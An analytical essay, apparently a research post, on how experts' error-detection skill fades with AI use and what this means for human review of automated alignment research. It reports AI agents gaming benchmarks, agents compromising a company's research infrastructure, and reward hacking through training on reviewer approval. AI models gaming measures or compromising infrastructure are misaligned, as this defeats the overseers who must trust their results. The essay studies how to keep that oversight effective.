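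The Polish doctors' six-point drop over about three months doesn't show that they lost two points a month, because Budzyń and colleagues compared one average from before the AI with one average from after it. The later period ended between 85 and 104 days after the AI arrived, depending on the clinic, and its average doesn't show how the doctors' performance changed during that time.

Suppose that AI caused the whole fall and that the later period lasted exactly 90 days. The doctors may have dropped from 28.4% to 22.4% on the first day and stayed there. Or they may have declined gradually, along an exponential curve:

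loss after *t* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/90))

Here *L* is the doctors' eventual loss, and 90 days is the time constant, the time in which 63% of that loss occurs. The average loss on this curve over the first 90 days is 37% of *L*, so an average loss of six points means that *L* is about 16 points. The doctors would find adenomas in about 18% of patients at day 90 and eventually in about 12%.

A loss that fades also fits. If the doctors lost 12 points at once and then recovered steadily over the 90 days, their average loss would again be six points, and by the end they would be as good as ever. Monthly detection rates would tell these histories apart:

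| If the loss was | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and stable | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Gradual and growing | 26.0% | 22.0% | 19.2% | About 12% |
| Sudden and fading | 18.4% | 22.4% | 26.4% | 28.4% |

The clinics' records should contain the dates needed to calculate monthly detection rates, though the numbers are small. The 648 unaided colonoscopies come to about 216 a month, so each monthly rate could easily be three percentage points off by chance. Monthly rates would be precise enough to distinguish a growing loss from a fading one, because the change from the first month to the third differs by nearly 15 points between the two, but not to reliably distinguish either from a stable loss. The researchers also left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic, where a sudden drop would have been easiest to see.

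The two averages can rule out only very slow declines. With a time constant of a year, an average loss of six percentage points in the first 90 days would imply an eventual loss of 53 points, but the doctors' detection rate started at only 28.4%. Even the three points that lost skill might plausibly account for would imply that the doctors would eventually find almost no adenomas. If AI caused much of the Polish fall, it did so within weeks or a few months.

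### Skills that people stop using

For over a century, psychologists have studied how fast skills fade, mostly by training people in a task and testing them again after a period without practice. They usually measure the loss in standard deviations. An average trainee who loses one standard deviation falls to a level that 84% of the group exceeded at the end of training.

The best-known summary is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, whose results Tatel (2023) reproduces in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. Across 178 results, performance fell by an average of about one standard deviation. The loss varied unevenly with time, at 1.0 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.3 after more than a year. Tatel points out that some of these studies had people memorise nonsense syllables, which are forgotten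 within days.

Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same era, but only those of skills that involve a physical action. The loss within the first week shrank to about 0.1, and the loss after more than a year grew to 2.5. A much larger analysis, with recent studies of medical staff and others, followed. In it, accuracy worsened by 0.08 standard deviations for every month without practice, and speed by 0.06. These are the predicted losses:

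| Time without practice | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 24 months | 2.12 | 1.66 |

According to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), people who stop practising lose half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

These figures are a poor guide to any particular job. Time without practice explained only about 14% of the variation among the accuracy results, and nearly half of the studies' breaks were shorter than a week. In an earlier article, *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), the same two psychologists wrote that definitive answers "remain elusive". Most participants had also learned the skill recently. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 articles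 on surgeons who take time out of training and concluded that the loss depends partly on how good the surgeon was beforehand. An endoscopist with 27 years' experience should therefore lose less than a student with a few weeks' training.

The more important difference is that experts who use AI rarely stop doing the task. Tatel's analysis suggests that even occasional practice greatly slows the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month, but the monthly decline was about 0.06 smaller when people had a few chances to perform the skill during the break. Occasional practice made no clear difference to speed.

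The amount of practice needed to maintain a skill can be very small. In *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians*, the physicians at risk of falling below the standard for putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe were those who did fewer than three intubations a year or supervised fewer than five. Spotting a small polyp is a different skill, but the Polish endoscopists averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the later period alone.

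### Which skills fade fastest

In Tatel's data, accuracy declined slightly faster than speed, although the difference could be due to chance. People also lost accuracy faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real ones, so they probably lose it more slowly at work than laboratory studies suggest.

Macnamara and colleagues cite research in which mental skills faded faster than physical ones, and the difference between Tatel's two figures for the first week is consistent with this. Tatel also found that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones. The two findings are compatible because a complex task can be largely physical, like suturing, and a simple one can be purely mental, like recalling a list. Tatel's complex tasks were also more often real ones, and that, rather than their complexity, may be why people retained them better.

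In nearly all of this work, researchers have tested whether people can still perform a procedure, not whether they can still notice that something has gone wrong. A study of heart surgeons comes closest to testing error detection.

### Surgeons and paramedics after breaks

Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, analysed 56,315 coronary bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania. Each extra day since the surgeon last operated was associated with a rise of up to 0.067 percentage points in the patient's risk of dying in hospital. In a National Public Radio story carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), Helmchen said that about 2,700 of every 100,000 such patients die, and that each day away adds about 70 deaths to that number. No single hospital would notice a difference that small. Among emergency patients of the busiest surgeons,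 whom surgeons have little chance to choose, the rise was 0.398 percentage points a day.

Hockenberry and Helmchen looked at costs to find out why. Costs per patient fell by up to 0.6% for each day a surgeon had been away. If surgeons came back clumsier, costs would rise, because they would need more time, tests and procedures. The researchers think returning surgeons are less likely to notice a dangerous complication, and so do not spend money treating it. If they are right, error-detection skill declines within days.

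This is an inference from bills, though, and nobody observed the surgeons missing anything. The cost model accounts for whether a patient died but not how soon, and patients who die early cost less. The measure also resets to zero after each operation, so the analysis assumes that one operation restores the surgeon's skill, which would make the loss more like a lack of warm-up than forgetting.

An earlier study of bypass surgery in Taiwan, by Hockenberry and two colleagues, suggests that the harm from a break grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Compared with breaks of up to two days, breaks of 3 to 14 days raised deaths by 11% to 14%, and longer breaks raised them by 22%.

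*The impact of short breaks from cardiac surgery on mortality* reports a small study in which patients were not significantly more likely to die if their surgeons had done no bypass operations in the previous calendar month. But those surgeons may have been doing other operations, and in Pennsylvania the time since any operation mattered much more than the time since the last bypass. Both results could be right if general surgical practice keeps a surgeon alert.

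Paramedics' skills seem to fade over months. *Paramedic exposure to out of hospital cardiac arrest resuscitation*, a study by Dyson and colleagues, linked ten years of cardiac arrests in the Australian state of Victoria to the number of resuscitations the paramedics had attended in the previous three years. According to *Paramedic Out-of-hospital Cardiac Arrest Case Volume*, patients whose crews had attended more than 17 in that period had 50% higher odds of survival than patients whose crews had attended six or fewer. Survival was lower if the last resuscitation was six months or more earlier. Career length made no difference. Similarly, recent hand-flying was linked to steadier flying among Ebbatson's pilots, but career hours were not.

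### How quickly people relearn

Relearning is usually much faster than learning. Tatel cites experiments from the early twentieth century in which people who had not used a motor skill for a long time needed far fewer attempts to regain their old level than they had needed to reach it.

Researchers can also miss a loss because people recover during the test. If someone misses her first golf putt by two feet and sinks the next nine, her average looks excellent, but the first putt showed what she had lost. In the same way, an endoscopist's average over 170 colonoscopies could hide worse care for the patients she saw in her first week without the software. In more than a quarter of Tatel's results, people did better after the break than at the end of training, most often after a week or less.

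Different parts of a skill can return at different rates. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. They took 34.1 minutes over 12 stitches, up from 28.5 after the course, and made 56 errors instead of 42. When they tried again after a break of about five minutes, they were as fast as they had been after the course. They still made about five more errors than they had then, though that gap could be chance, and the examiner still rated the quality of their work lower. Some of the loss may only have been a lack of warm-up, since the students had practised on six stitches before the original test and on none a year later.

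Good teaching helps more than repetition alone. *How do paramedics learn and maintain the skill of tracheal intubation?* describes a randomised trial in which paramedics retrained in placing breathing tubes in children, typically about a year after their last assessment. Their skill had declined more the longer the gap. A lecture and demonstration followed by practice with an instructor improved their performance significantly, but watching a video or practising alone did not.

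Skills can take much more work to recover after a long absence. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* covers an American programme for doctors returning to practice. Only 24% of them were competent with little or no further training, and 69% needed a structured course. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse. By contrast, when British eye surgeons resumed cataract operations after an eight-month pause during the pandemic, 29% said they had difficulties, mainly the less experienced ones.

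### Three explanations with different speeds

After routinely using AI, experts working without it may find fewer faults than they used to because they try less hard, want more evidence before reporting a fault, search differently, or have lost ability through disuse. These causes act at different speeds, so the timing of the decline is a clue to its cause and to how easily it can be reversed.

Experts' effort and their threshold for flagging a case can change within minutes. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined over 170,000 readings by seven readers at an English screening centre. After a break of more than an hour, the readers recalled more women for further tests in their first ten cases than in the next ten. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a study of 360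 readers, the share of cancers they caught did not change over the 200 cases after a break. The seven readers in the smaller study therefore probably changed how readily they recalled women, while their ability to see cancers stayed the same.

If the cause is less effort or a stricter criterion for reporting errors, people should recover without practice as soon as they have a reason to try or hear that they are reporting too little. Those with a stricter criterion should also raise fewer false alarms. The chatbot experiments fit this explanation best, since the participants whom Cruces and colleagues paid for performance did no worse after using AI. It could also explain the Polish result, which Budzyń and colleagues blame on lower motivation and focus. Doctors who had become less careful in general would also have done worse on the days with AI, as the Polish doctors did.

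Search habits probably change over weeks, but that is a guess because nobody has timed it. Macnamara and colleagues cite evidence that information from an automated system changes where people look, and Troya's viewers moved their eyes less when the software's boxes were on the screen. A doctor who has come to wait for a box may not know it, so telling her to try harder would only partly help. She would have to work through enough unaided cases to rebuild her old search pattern, and recordings of her gaze would show it returning. This mechanism underlies Pedersen's suggestion that the Polish loss was real but temporary, though the Yokohama doctors worked both with and without AI for three years with no visible decline.

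If disuse causes the loss, the loss should grow over months or years. Money or a reminder should not reverse it immediately, and practice should reduce it quickly, though not all at once. The long-haul pilots fit this pattern because they no longer landed aircraft very often. The radiotherapy planners might also fit, if their slowness was real, since they had handed most of the planning to the software. The Anthropic employee who had not written code for five months might fit too, but only for writing code, since they were presumably still reading plenty of it.

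For experts who still do part of the work unaided, disuse is the least likely cause of a rapid fall. A drop within days or weeks probably comes mostly from changes in effort, criterion or habit, and most of it should reverse within a similar time once the AI is gone. Loss through disuse is harder to anticipate and takes longer to repair, and short studies cannot detect it. In Tatel's estimates, accuracy falls by about half a standard deviation after three months, even when people stop practising completely, and the Polish study covered only three months of partial use.

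### Losing a skill without noticing

Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI could make skills fade faster than earlier automation did. An autopilot follows fixed rules to do part of a pilot's job, and typically returns control when conditions leave its normal range. An AI assistant recognises patterns, weighs possible outcomes and suggests what to do, which is the thinking that used to make someone an expert. If skills that depend on thought fade fastest, experts who use AI should lose their skills sooner.

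They also think the expert may not notice the decline, because she is still doing the job. People who stop altogether know they are out of practice, but as long as her operations go well, a surgeon whose AI helps her choose a technique has no reason to wonder how she would manage without it.

This paper was theoretical, and in 2024 its authors knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. The evidence they relied on is weaker than they suggest. They describe "major declines" in the thinking skills of Casner's pilots, but the researchers tested those pilots only once and so did not measure a decline. Endoscopists and radiologists also still look at every image when they use AI, so it takes over only some of their thinking.

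The evidence is also mixed on whether people notice their skills declining. Some of Rani's participants thought the chatbot had taught them to spot fakes while their scores were falling. But at least three of the radiotherapy planners said they had become slower, and one Anthropic engineer admitted to "atrophying". These people noticed they were getting worse at producing work, which is obvious as soon as they try to do it. Missing a fault feels the same as finding nothing wrong, so experts are much less likely to notice that they have become worse at checking.

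The record of earlier technologies is more encouraging. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem-solving. Another meta-analysis, of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Few people now think that literacy has made us less intelligent, though Plato worried that writing would weaken memory. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might be different because it composes as well as stores and calculates, but they regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

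The study of older adults has little bearing on experts. People who are still mentally sharp are more likely to take up new technology, and general cognitive health is not the same as a particular skill that someone has handed to a machine. Research on navigation, which Margondai and colleagues also cite, is a closer comparison. Habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, although this is only a correlation.

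The calculator studies are the best evidence against general alarm about skill loss, but pupils who use calculators normally still learn arithmetic by hand, and a teacher marks their answers. An expert who uses AI on every case and seldom finds out what she missed lacks both the unaided practice and the regular feedback.

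## What the speed of decline means for automating alignment research

People who review AI-run alignment research could end up using AI on every case and rarely finding out what they missed. How much it would matter if they lost skill depends on which tasks people keep under the plans for automating this research, and for how long.

### The plans and their dates

OpenAI has given the firmest dates. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled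 researcher a few days.

The company is keeping the March 2028 date. It wants an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" on alignment as well as making AI more capable. It admits it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The company chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. Even so, the agents tried to game the measure. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak supervisor and told the strong model to always choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model judge whether code was correct, but ran the code and used the result instead.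 The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They concluded that "human oversight remains essential" and that people must inspect both the results and the methods.

The second experiment, which Anthropic published in August, left less for people to do. Claude looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An AI monitor read every method before it ran, and each method was scored on public benchmarks. On deception, Claude's methods on average closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score. Six experienced safety researchers closed 20%, though they could not revise their proposals after seeing results. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.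 Anthropic writes that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the general case for this strategy in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would then do the remaining work much faster. He distinguishes building an alignment MVP from "hand-off", when people no longer meaningfully help keep the research safe or good. Before hand-off, an alignment MVP may still depend on people evaluating its work.

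### What people would judge, and for how long

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute sketch how people's role in alignment research might change. Early on, agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models. People judge whether the results hold outside the experiments, whether a model has really improved or only learned to score well, and whether the combined evidence is good enough to deploy the next model. Later, agents propose whole research programmes and increasingly write the overall safety assessment, while people evaluate finished work, much as a funding body judges the results of a grant.

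None of these plans includes a point at which people can stop judging. OpenAI's dates imply that they will need to do so for at least 18 months from September 2026, and the automated researcher it hopes to have in March 2028 would still work under supervision. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, reviewers might have to keep their skill for longer than the three years of the Yokohama study.

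Carlsmith also describes a way of working that would make that skill hard to maintain. A fully automated process could run ahead so that people don't slow the research down, while they evaluate its output and step in only when they find a problem. This is close to the job of Bainbridge's plant operator. Carlsmith presents it as possible in principle, "if things are going well". *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover to AI researchers might seem fine at first, which would make it easy to get complacent.

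### Working without AI and catching its mistakes

Reviewers may need to work without AI when it is unavailable or untrusted, and they also need to catch its mistakes when they use it. Colonoscopies done with the software off measure only the ability to work without AI.

An AI company could suddenly need reviewers who can find errors without AI. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. A company in that position might want people to recheck the agents' recent work without help from the same model. But it could probably use an older model or another company's, so its reviewers would rarely have to work without any AI.

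Reviewers of automated alignment research need to catch the AI's mistakes every day, and automation bias can make them miss some from the start. In Taib's study, mammogram readers missed many more cancers when an AI had left them unmarked. This happened within 60 mammograms, far too soon for the readers to have lost any skill. How fast skill fades therefore matters less here than whether reviewers check the AI's work carefully.

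Skill still matters because it may protect people from being misled. In Dratsch's study, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. A reviewer who loses skill might also become easier to mislead, but a comparison between different radiologists cannot establish that.

The AI's mistakes may also become harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives two reasons. First, training AI on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Second, AI makes mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model.

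Training an AI on reviewers' approval can lower their catch rate even if they lose no skill. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the 50 careless ones and 30% of the 50 subtle ones, or 60 in all. Training on the reviewers' verdicts then eliminates 40 of the careless errors. The reviewers now catch 24 of the remaining 60, so their catch rate has dropped from 60% to 40%, although slightly fewer errors get through than before (36 instead of 40). A company therefore can't conclude that its reviewers are losing skill just because they catch a smaller share of the AI's real mistakes.

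A real loss of skill could also make the AI worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If reviewers approve flawed work and the company trains its next model on those approvals, the model learns to produce more of the same flaws.

### An illustration using the Polish figures

No one knows how many errors alignment researchers catch in AI-run research, or whether that number is falling, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

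In Poland, unaided ADR fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or to about 79% of its earlier level. If a reviewer who catches 60% of errors without AI help declined in the same proportion, she would catch about 47%. She would then miss 53 errors in every 100 instead of 40, about a third more.

The proportion carries over better than the six points do. ADR is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the doctor's chance of finding at least one in such a patient. If the patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, that chance must have fallen by a fifth. If they were not, as several of the study's critics suspect, the loss was smaller. Lost skill probably explains at most half of the Polish fall, so the table also gives the result for half:

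| Catch rate at the start | After the full Polish fall | Increase in missed errors | After half the Polish fall | Increase in missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 9% | 27% | 5% |
| 60% | 47% | 32% | 54% | 16% |
| 90% | 71% | 190% | 80% | 95% |

The same loss of skill does far more damage when the reviewer starts out good. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would miss almost three times as many as before, while one who catches 30% already misses most errors, so the loss adds little. In the trials with planted errors, scientific reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them. If alignment researchers are no better, their low initial catch rate is a bigger problem than any decline.

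### How long it would take to notice

A company could look for such a fall by testing its reviewers twice with planted errors. This formula gives the number of errors needed each time:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.47 × 0.53) ÷ (0.60 − 0.47)² ≈ 227

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm about the team to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. So the company needs roughly 230 planted errors before and 230 after. To detect a fall half the size of the Polish one, it would need about 950 each time.

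Planted errors also have to be rare, because reviewers who come to expect them will flag more items, as people do when faults are common. If the company plants one error in every 20 items, 230 errors need 4,600 items. Twenty engineers who each review ten code changes a day would finish in 23 working days. Twenty researchers who each check two experiments a day would need 115 working days, or more than five months, and the same again for the second test. The decline in Poland appeared within about three months, and one that fast could be over before the researchers finished their first test.

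These figures are for the whole team. One engineer would take 460 working days to see 230 planted errors. The real numbers would also be somewhat higher because reviewers and errors vary. The company would need two sets of errors and should give half the reviewers each set first, so that a harder second set doesn't look like lost skill. It should also count false alarms, to distinguish a loss of skill from a change in how readily reviewers flag errors.

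AI companies have already missed the best time to first test their staff's error-detection skill, which was before the staff began using AI for most of their work. A test now would measure people who have used it heavily for a year or more. If they lost skill in the first few months, the company would record the lower level as normal.

### AI development and the proposed waiting period

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. The two tests of experiment reviewers would take about ten and a half months, and at that rate the length would grow roughly sixfold in that time. Errors modelled on the AI in use at the first test would be badly out of date by the second. A company would therefore need a fixed set of errors to track its reviewers' skill and a fresh set to measure how well they catch the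 kinds of errors the current model makes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

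Amodei's proposed wait would not give reviewers a break from AI, and he did not propose it to protect their skill. Gould and Bostock point out that research would continue with the best model already in use. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, they therefore estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

The wait could still help reviewers by giving them time to study the new model's typical mistakes before it does research on a large scale. Companies could also use each wait to test reviewers with planted errors. Sixty days contain about 43 working days, enough for the twenty engineers to encounter 230 planted errors. The twenty researchers would see only about 86, too few to reliably detect a decline as large as the Polish one.

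Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which Häggström (2026) argues is far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In ten working days, the engineers would see about 100 planted errors, enough to detect a fall in the share they catch from 60% to about 40%. The wait also covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted by Häggström. A new Claude model therefore seems free to do alignment research from its first day, so the people checking that research might get no extra time.

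### Whether people need to keep the skill

The evidence for this loss of skill is thin. Of the colonoscopy studies, only the Polish one found a loss among experienced doctors, and all of them involve searching images, while checking an experiment is mostly reasoning. The problem is therefore unproven at AI companies, but nobody has tested for it there. Testing reviewers by planting one error in every 20 items would take about 5% of their time, plus the work of creating the errors.

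Machines might also take over the checking. Proof assistants check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so no reviewer has to find the faulty step. A person still has to check that the theorem means what everyone thinks it means. That can be hard in mathematics, and nobody has a mathematical statement of "this model will not deceive people". Carlsmith is optimistic about automating research that people can test by experiment or with formal methods. He worries more about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking hard about it. He proposes automating the testable kind first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

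AI can also correct experts. Claude would have caught some of the bugs that Anthropic's engineers missed, and it sometimes suggests a better next step in research. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. In April 2026, the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

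That figure overstates the AI's ability, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The judge in both tests was another Claude, which may prefer suggestions like its own. A model with that preference would be a poor judge of its own research.

In Anthropic's August experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and then read about 1,600 records of it for signs of cheating, which it found in 39. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten papers that agree may provide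 little more evidence than one.

Anthropic also sees an advantage in the August experiment because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This removes one source of error. But people chose the benchmarks, and Anthropic acknowledges that these only approximate real misbehaviour and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Someone still has to judge whether a good score means a safe model. People who relied on benchmarks for routine questions would get less practice at that judgement.

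Trust in how the AI works could replace some of the checking. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code. A review that might catch innocent bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones is still good enough if the manager has reason to believe the employee is honest. Similarly, evidence that an AI is trying to do good research would lower the standard its reviewers have to meet. But this evidence also comes from alignment research, so somebody has to check it.

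*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System who once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because the technology can handle many of those complications. Reviewers' skill at detecting errors might likewise become unnecessary before its loss does any harm.

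But surgeons had two decades, and they could see when a patient developed a complication. Alignment research lacks such safe feedback, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, because a company that trusts an over-optimistic safety assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith agrees that errors may do more harm in alignment research than in ordinary AI development, where a company can repeat a failed training run. He takes some comfort that poor evaluation also slows ordinary development, which gives companies a commercial reason to improve evaluation.

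### Remedies

Nobody seems to have tested whether any remedy preserves experts' error-detection skill over months of AI use, so the evidence for each remedy is indirect.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues proposed regular periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off. Levartovsky and Kopylov proposed similar sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. The Polish doctors were already doing something similar, since they did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused their decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Yokohama doctors also worked both with and without AI and showed no decline.

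Practising without AI should help most when skill declines from disuse. In Tatel's data, even a few chances to practise greatly slowed the loss of accuracy. It is less clear that practice would help someone who has stopped trying or has got used to waiting for the AI's suggestions. The amount of practice also matters, since aviation's rule of three landings in 90 days does not keep long-haul pilots accurate.

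How much output people lose by practising without AI depends on how much the AI helps. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the typical respondent estimated that Claude let them produce about four times as much. On that estimate, one AI-off day a week would reduce a person's output by about 15%, and half a day a month by less than 2%. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, so the loss would be smaller too. Reviewers could practise with even less lost output by hiding the AI reviewer's comments on some of the work they check.

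Planting errors in the work that reviewers check measures their skill, and may also maintain it if they learn afterwards what they missed. Alignment researchers seldom get that feedback any other way. There is some evidence that feedback matters, since the paramedics who retrained with an instructor improved and those who practised alone did not. The company needs to record every planted error and remove it before anyone relies on the work.

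Planting errors that resemble the AI's own is harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. It also suggests using finished research projects whose results are known but too recent to be in the model's training data. The exercise would show which kinds of error people working with AI miss, which matters more for daily work than what people catch alone.

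**Judging before seeing the AI's decision.** Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, so making people commit to a judgement first should reduce automation bias. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues likewise suggest that techniques that force people to stop and think might restore critical thinking.

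Radiologists using the older mammography software already worked this way, reading each image before they called up the marks. Du-Crow's volunteers searched less of the image when they knew that prompts were coming, so people may treat the first judgement as a formality. Scoring it might prevent that, and would also give the company a continuous record of what its reviewers catch without AI, so it would need fewer planted errors. For an AI-run experiment, the reviewer could write down what result she expects, and what would make her doubt it, before she opens the agent's report.

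Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents so that their attention does not lapse. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users get so many permission requests that they stop reading what they approve. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display supports short shifts for such monitoring. The evidence for short shifts is weaker when people inspect each item. In the study of 360 mammogram readers, detection of cancers held steady over 200 cases. Rotation would be difficult in alignment research because the field is young and has few experts. Asking reviewers for fewer and more important approvals might help as much.

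Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that some hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before its trainees can use it, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. This vetting mainly guards against never-skilling, where trainees never learn a skill, and does less for doctors who already have the skill. Eric Poon of Duke Health told the meeting that Tanner covered that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and that hospitals have to work out which skills doctors need to retain.

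No published results seem to show whether these safeguards work. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest auditing doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and endoscopy clinics could do that now. Many already track each doctor's ADR, so they would only have to record whether the software was on.
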